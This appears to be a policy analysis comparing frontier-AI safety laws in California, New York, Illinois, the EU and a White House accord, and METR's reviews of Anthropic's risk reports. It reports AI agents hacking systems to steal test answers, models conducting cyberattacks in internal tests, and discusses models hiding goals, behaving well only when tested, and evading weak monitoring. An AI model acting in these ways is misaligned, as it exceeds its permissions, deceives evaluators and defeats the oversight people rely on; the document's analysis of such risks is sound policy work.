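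California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, brought under older laws, is the closest the state has come to a ruling on adequacy. But the state sued four months after the attack, and any standard the court sets will be based on the facts of that attack.

Stanford Law School gave SB 53 the second-lowest of four grades for governance because the law has no dedicated regulator and splits its functions among existing agencies. A dedicated regulator would add expertise, but like the Attorney General, it would have no standard to enforce unless the legislature also gave it one.

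### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's guide, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the amended act copies California's requirements for frameworks but creates a dedicated office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The department has some relevant experience because it already handles reports of cyberattacks on the companies it regulates.

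Large developers will fund the office through a compulsory fee, so it may be able to hire specialists without competing for money in the state budget, though it would still have to contend with AI companies' salaries. The companies also can't withhold the fee to punish a critical regulator, as they could with an evaluator they had hired. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that developers can face a penalty of $1,000 a day for not paying.

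The office can make rules after publishing a draft and considering comments. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, quotes the phrase "additional reporting or publication requirements" from the act. None of the three firms' guides lists a power to approve or reject a framework.

The office could still use its rules to make frameworks easier to judge. It could probably require each developer to explain why it believes its safeguards are sufficient, or to publish the probability of a catastrophe that it considers acceptable, which none of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study did. Both would be reporting requirements. A rule that capped the acceptable probability at one in a million per year would be harder to defend in court, because it would regulate the risk itself. A developer challenging the rule could point out that lawmakers had removed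 the original act's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The act forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. Filing is a condition of operating, as a license would be, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so a developer with a very weak framework could still file a fully compliant one.

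New York's Attorney General will enforce the duty to follow a framework, and the new office can pass on incident reports and risk summaries. From January 2028, the office must also report to the governor and legislature, and can recommend changes to the act. Recommending changes may be its most useful power if its staff conclude that frameworks are too weak.

The amendments also removed the act's protections for whistleblowers. New York's general employment law may still protect some of them, but California specifically protects staff who report a catastrophic danger. An employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator that a company's engineers consider its threshold far too high.

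### The European Union's duty to reduce risk

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", a duty that neither American law contains. These risks include large-scale threats to public health and safety. The act presumes that a model is covered if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

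Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet this duty. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a framework and follow it, much as in California. But Article 55 still applies, so the company's framework isn't the only standard it must meet. If the hypothetical company operated in Europe, regulators could argue that it had failed to mitigate a biological risk, even if it had followed its framework perfectly. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it must still show that it complies with Article 55 in another adequate way.

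The code also requires each company to assess its own framework at least once a year, checking both whether it is suitable for the risks and whether the company has followed it. The company must keep the framework at least up to the state of the art, a standard that other companies and researchers can raise. Before releasing a model, it must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. SB 53 doesn't require such an explanation.

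A company that updates its framework must add a changelog describing how and why it changed, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the new version within five business days of confirming the update. In California it has 30 days and can redact the text. A vague changelog is less of a problem for the AI Office than for the public, because the office can compare the old and new versions. The code only requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks, and only where necessary to deal with systemic risks.

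The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts, and test a model itself, including by examining source code. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

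The Commission doesn't have to approve a framework before a company uses it, and the standard for judging one is still vague. Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, and under the code each company proposes its own risk tiers and explains why they are acceptable. If a developer accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe and the AI Office thought the limit should be 1 in 100,000, the office would have no number in the act to cite, so it would have to persuade the developer or defend its decision in court.

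A lack of expertise may be an even greater constraint. In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but their work also included research policy and support for European AI companies. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert the office to dangerous models. By early December the office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show how well it can use them.

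### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are better evidence of what skilled outsiders can learn, because METR has specialist staff and has seen unpublished material. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

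The longest argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument has eight main claims. One is that Anthropic's models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't discovered. Others concern safeguards, such as software that monitors what models do inside the company.

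METR published its response on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

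The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

These conclusions are consistent, because models with inadequate safeguards can still be fairly safe if they can't do serious harm. If that is the main reason Anthropic's models are safe, METR's reassurance could stop being valid when the company trains a more capable one.

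The reviewers also saw examples that had been left out of the public report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that read only the public version could have overestimated the monitoring.

METR had already agreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, but METR found the sample too small and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Given only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests supported Anthropic's conclusion and no one had publicly reported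 the model automating a whole field.

A regulator would therefore need its own evidence as well as the company's files. The May review also shows that a careful reader can find plain mistakes, such as treating a missing answer as a "no", without resolving every scientific question about AI risk.

### What more access added

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outsiders to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and to know information it can't publish because criminals or competitors could use it.

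After using that access, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models might have crossed a threshold. The August report had concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, though the company had become less confident of this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

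If a company alone decides whether it has crossed a threshold, its safeguards may start late even when the framework is well designed. In California, the Attorney General would have to prove that the company had crossed the threshold. But in this case, a specialist team with unusual access could conclude only that it was plausible the company had done so.

The public can't judge whether a framework is adequate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe which ones depended on redacted material. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic, who had the full evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

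Redactions mattered less in an earlier project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess risks from the AI agents they used internally, and METR noted few redactions that were important to its conclusions. How much the public learns can therefore vary greatly between agreements.

METR also works with the companies' permission. A regulator with a legal right to evidence would be in a stronger position, because a company couldn't end the relationship after a bad review. But a regulator that kept the evidence secret would be asking for the same trust that companies now ask for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise, Cotra argues, outsiders will struggle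 to tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

### Whether tests can prove that a model is safe

Some researchers doubt that even a regulator with full powers could verify the most important safety claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, focus on tests of a model's behaviour. Such tests can show that a model is able to write malware, because testers can see the malware it writes. They are much worse at showing that a model has no hidden goal, because a model that conceals its goal during a test may behave exactly like one without it.

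For example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden goal, and that every model without one passes a certain test. If the 100 always recognize the test and behave well, all 1,000 will pass. A model that passes still has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden goal, so passing is not evidence that it is safe. If half of the 100 fail the test, then 950 models will pass, 50 of them dangerous, and the chance falls to about 5 percent.

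An imperfect test can therefore still be useful, but the regulator has to know roughly how often it works. That is hard to measure because nobody can count the models that deceived every evaluator. METR (2026) raised a related problem in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with the report mainly over whether the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the evidence that the model was well behaved.

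Researchers can estimate how often a test works by giving some models hidden goals and checking whether investigators find them. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment of this kind, in which teams with tools for examining a model's internal workings did much better than a team without access to the data. Anthropic's August report also draws on the company's experience with deliberately adversarial training, but concludes from it only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". A goal that arose by accident might be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

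Examining a model's internal activity might help more. A linear probe is a simple statistical tool that detects patterns in that activity, such as one that appears when a model is being deceptive. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. If a probe could also catch 95 percent of whole models with hidden goals and wrongly flag only 1 percent of safe models, 5 dangerous models and 891 safe ones would pass in the example above. The chance that a passing model was dangerous would fall from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent.

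But the researchers measured those rates on single responses in scenarios they had designed, and a real hidden goal might leave a different pattern. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are too immature to close the gap alone. The methods also require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have. The EU's powers to test models might give the AI Office that access, but SB 53 gives no agency a routine right to it.

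Seth and Sankarapu rate California's law, SB 53, as harder to verify than the EU's. They are right that it gives regulators less access, but they wrongly treat it as requiring evidence that a model has no catastrophic abilities. The limits of testing are a bigger problem for the EU, where regulators may have to decide whether a company has reduced a risk enough.

Dangerous abilities, like hidden goals, can be hard to rule out. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found that they weren't hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Testing alone couldn't have supported this estimate, which also relied on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

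Regulators in other industries also rely on estimates. Aviation authorities, for example, don't require proof that an aircraft will never crash. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. This is a good reason for regulators to demand a larger safety margin for AI, but not to ignore uncertain evidence.

A company could also make a model's goals matter less by limiting what the model can do. If the company's safeguards would stop an attack whether or not the model was misaligned, a regulator could test them without determining the model's goals. Seth and Sankarapu think both kinds of evidence are necessary. Testing safeguards seems the more practical place to start, although METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest the results might not be reassuring.

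Cotra thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too general to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. For example, companies publish results on tests of good behavior, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore thinks investigators should focus on producing new evidence before anyone tries to certify that a company is safe.

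These limits are a strong reason not to officially approve frontier models as safe, but only a weak reason to stop regulators from rejecting bad frameworks. An official can see that a framework has no capability thresholds, or that a threshold wouldn't cover a model that already gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The official can identify these flaws without proving that any other framework is safe.

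In less obvious cases, the outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a developer can't show that the risk from a new model is low, and the regulator can't show that it is high. The developer must add safeguards or wait if it has the burden of proof, but can go ahead if the regulator has it. The EU's rules put some of the burden on each side. A company that signs the code must justify the risk it accepts, but the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can require more safeguards. Under SB 53, the developer can go ahead unless its own framework requires it to stop.

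## Ways to add a standard set by someone else

The hypothetical company with the very high threshold for biological weapons complies with SB 53 because it alone sets that threshold. American lawmakers, campaigners and companies have suggested several additions to such laws. Most are less sweeping than the EU's system, and only some would take the choice of threshold away from the company.

| Remedy | Who would set the standard | Would the hypothetical company have to change? |
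|---|---|---|
| A general duty of care | Courts, case by case | Probably, if the state sued |
| Audits like those in Illinois | Still the company | No |
| Minimum standards from an agency | The agency | Yes, if the minimum covered biological thresholds |
| The White House accord | Still the company | No |
| OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 | The legislature, for one kind of incident | Only in how it secures and monitors models |

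### A duty to take reasonable care

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks and crimes, or comparably grave harm. Developers would still have written their own safety protocols, but courts would have treated a protocol as evidence of care, not as the standard itself. The bill listed factors for courts to consider, including the protocol's quality, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

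New York's original RAISE Act had a simpler rule that barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that the act improved on SB 53 because it would give the state recourse against companies that failed to protect the public.

Under either rule, the hypothetical company could no longer defend itself by pointing out that its model was below the threshold the company had set. The state would argue that a careful company would have set a lower threshold, and could cite any rival that had protected a similar model better.

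American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula named after Judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. In symbols, this is *B < P × L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is how much the precaution reduces the probability of that loss.

Suppose proper safeguards would cost the company $20 million, and an attack would do $1 trillion in damage. If the safeguards reduce the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000, they prevent an expected $100 million in damage, and the company was careless to leave them out. If they reduce it by only 1 in 1 million, they prevent an expected $1 million, and the company acted reasonably.

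Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so each side would find experts who supported its number. A company couldn't be sure before a release that a court would agree with its judgment, and a cautious company might hold back a model that was safe enough. This uncertainty is the biggest drawback of a duty of care. Courts might also be too lenient, since Edelman's research suggests that judges often defer to common procedures when they can't easily tell whether those procedures work.

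Detailed rules can go out of date, a problem that a duty of care avoids. As safeguards become better and cheaper, *B* falls, and a court can expect more of a company without any change in the law.

The timing of enforcement also matters. The final version of SB 1047 allowed the main civil penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Until someone misused the hypothetical company's model, the state's best option would probably have been to ask a court to order the company to stop.

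Wiener told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. He is probably right about the bill's reporting rules, which would have applied when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It is less clear that OpenAI would have violated the duty of care. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, which is far less serious than causing mass casualties. The state would have had to argue that agents capable of this hack could also have done something far worse.

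New York dropped its own standard in March 2026, when it amended its act to remove the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and adopt California's rules on frameworks. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The hypothetical company would comply with the amended act, so the law ARI had recommended now has the same gap as SB 53.

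Other laws fill part of this gap, but they usually apply only after someone has been harmed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a class action against OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face hack, and nobody could have brought that case before the attack.

### What auditors will check in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Section 10 repeats almost word for word the ten subjects that SB 53 requires a framework to cover. It also requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting January 1, 2028.

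Under the act, auditors will check whether a company complies, but they do not have to judge whether following its framework would keep risk acceptably low. The act calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) also reads as the section on frameworks. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and recommend better ways to ensure compliance.

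The act comes closest to a test of adequacy where it requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out its framework. An auditor could use this requirement to criticize a company whose head of safety can't delay a release. But a company with a bad framework could still pass, because the assessment only covers whether the company is able to follow it.

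An auditor of the hypothetical company would confirm that it had run its test and that the model had fallen below the threshold. The company could then publish a clean report. Readers who didn't know what the auditor had checked might think an expert had found the model safe, so such an audit could make a weak framework look stronger. If the company encouraged that mistake, it might violate the ban on misleading statements, which Illinois also copied from California.

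The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. To protect the auditor's independence, the act forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the results. But a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

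Financial auditing has the same weakness. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to set rules for the auditors of public companies and inspect them. SB 1047 would have given its Board of Frontier Models part of that role for AI, but Illinois has no equivalent. Its act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which the profession developed mostly for financial accounts.

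Even so, the audits should make it much easier to find out whether companies keep their promises, which California has struggled to do. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows why a legal right to information matters. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate only events between June 26 and July 13, even though it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. In Illinois, a company must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises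 without taking notes, but it can't exclude questions about compliance to avoid embarrassment.

The state will see less than the auditor, because the act gives officials access only to a redacted version of the report. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Another clause keeps unredacted copies that the state holds secret from the public, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

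Published reports could also help other states. If a company uses the same framework in Illinois and California, and an Illinois auditor finds that the company skipped a promised test, California's Attorney General will have a good reason to investigate. The deleted California audit requirement would have covered much the same questions, though only from 2030.

Legislators could also ask auditors to judge whether a safety framework is adequate, but the auditors would need a standard set by someone else, at least while companies choose their own auditors. Otherwise, if one auditor accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe and another insisted on 1 in 1 million, a company could hire the first.

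### Minimum standards from an agency

ARI argued in a 2025 critique that federal agencies should be able to start a formal process for setting standards and then hold companies to them. These standards could draw on best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments and include minimum safety measures.

This would be the most direct way to deal with the hypothetical company. Suppose an agency required safeguards for any model that gives trained biologists significant help with a weapon, beyond what they could find in public sources. The company would have to lower its threshold before releasing the model, and the state wouldn't have to persuade a court that the old threshold was unreasonable. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

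The agency could raise standards considerably by making the best provisions in companies' existing frameworks compulsory. In SaferAI's study, a hypothetical framework combining the best provisions from twelve companies scored about three times the median. But copying from companies would limit what the agency could require. None of the twelve had stated the probability of harm it would accept, so the agency would have to write that provision itself.

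Companies would also influence the standard by advising the agency or standards body that writes it. Much of that advice has to come from the industry, because few other people know how frontier models work. Companies that know their best promises may become compulsory also have a reason to make fewer of them, unless they expect the new rule to hurt their rivals more than it hurts them.

Legislatures face this pressure too. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the tech industry. If the law made an agency publish a draft and respond to comments, the agency would at least have to set its standard publicly.

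An agency could also choose the wrong standard too early. If it required a particular test of biological knowledge, and models soon passed that test whether or not they were dangerous, companies would spend money on results that were little use for judging danger. ARI proposes letting the agency update its rules, including which companies they cover and what frameworks must contain. This is sensible, since Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree on the change. But rules that officials can change quickly are also harder for companies to plan around and easier for officials to misuse.

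ARI also wants federal experts to have emergency powers if a catastrophe is happening or about to happen. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the government can already act suddenly in ways no AI law had defined. A statute could make such action more predictable by defining what counts as an emergency and setting out how a company can appeal.

Another federal program shows the risk of keeping official standards secret. The executive order of June 2026 required a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls it "secretive". Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test for biological weapons could help someone build one. But if officials also keep the pass mark secret, the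 public can't tell whether they treat companies equally or whether the standard is any higher than the companies' own.

### The White House's minimum standards

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, President Trump's September 2026 accord with AI companies, also promises minimum standards, but the companies will write them. It has four main points and is under 400 words long. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) describes it as self-regulation.

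Under the accord, companies should have "robust internal controls" on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop their models from accidentally hacking other systems, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent committee of the board review their progress. Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

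The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published dates agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

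Because these standards are internal, the hypothetical company could adopt its existing threshold as its minimum and meet the January deadline without changing anything. Its auditor could then confirm that the company had met that minimum. The accord is weaker in this respect than SB 53, which lets the state penalize a company for breaking its own rules.

State law could still give the accord some legal force, because California's ban on misleading statements could cover false claims about these controls. If a company copied its new standards into the safety framework the law requires, it would also have to follow them until it revised the framework.

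The accord may matter more for what it leads to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". If the six companies end up with similar controls, an agency could later make the common ones compulsory, as ARI proposed. But Congress may treat the accord as a reason not to legislate, even though nobody outside the companies has decided what the minimum should be.

### OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53

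California could also add outside standards by amending SB 53. Newsom has said that the law "does a little, not enough", according to ARI, and his office says it was designed to be updated.

On August 21, 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked that California's AI safety law "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law.

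The hack fell outside the law partly because lawmakers had narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident in September 2025, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At the August hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services confirmed that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web, OpenAI defined serious incidents as behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

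The definition fits the Hugging Face hack well, but it might not fit the next incident. If agents took over another company's website but couldn't reach anything confidential, the developer could argue that this was not a serious incident. If agents escaped onto the internet but attacked nobody, that might not count either, although it would be a useful warning.

This proposal would set a narrow outside standard. The legislature would decide which incidents developers must look for, and developers would probably keep much of the choice about how to look. The hypothetical company would have to watch for hacking while it trained its models and might need better security, but it could keep its threshold for biological weapons.

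These measures would be expensive. OpenAI said that stronger security for its own training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such costs could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the measures might still be necessary. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the proposal would do little to protect OpenAI from small companies unless lawmakers also lowered that limit.

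The changes don't appear to have become law. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and neither Wiener nor Newsom's office responded when asked for comment. Unfinished bills in California expire at the end of each two-year session, so the proposal would have to start again in the new legislature.

A different amendment could deal with the hypothetical company directly. SB 53 now requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature could instead require thresholds that identify those abilities, and safeguards for any model that reaches one. The statute already counts expert-level help with a biological weapon as a source of catastrophic risk, so the company's threshold would then be unlawful. A duty to list every material change to a framework would give the public more information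 but would not change the threshold.

This amendment would need no new agency and would leave developers free to choose their own tests. But it would bring back some of the uncertainty of a duty of care, because courts would have to decide how much help is "expert-level", and companies might wait years for a ruling. The maximum penalty would also remain $1 million, a small amount to pay for releasing a valuable model.

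### State remedies and federal law

Congress could pass a law that overrides (pre-empts) any of these state remedies. Members have tried before, but Congress has not agreed on a national AI law, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes one. The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from acting on their own.

Companies have a fair complaint if every state writes different rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while DLA Piper sees an emerging national standard for transparency. Both descriptions are partly right. California, New York and Illinois require much the same framework, so one document may satisfy all three. But a company has 15 days to report a critical incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states, and only Illinois will require an audit.

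OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants that standard to include mandatory safety rules and a way to pause development. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

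The contents of a national law matter more than whether one exists. ARI wrote its critique to oppose making SB 53 the federal standard. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, Illinois would lose its audits, and no state could add a duty of care. California can fix a mistake in its own law within a year or so, but a weak national standard might last much longer.

Illinois's emergency management agency can let companies follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict on incident reports and includes comparable independent audits. A federal law that overrode the state law would not have to meet either condition.
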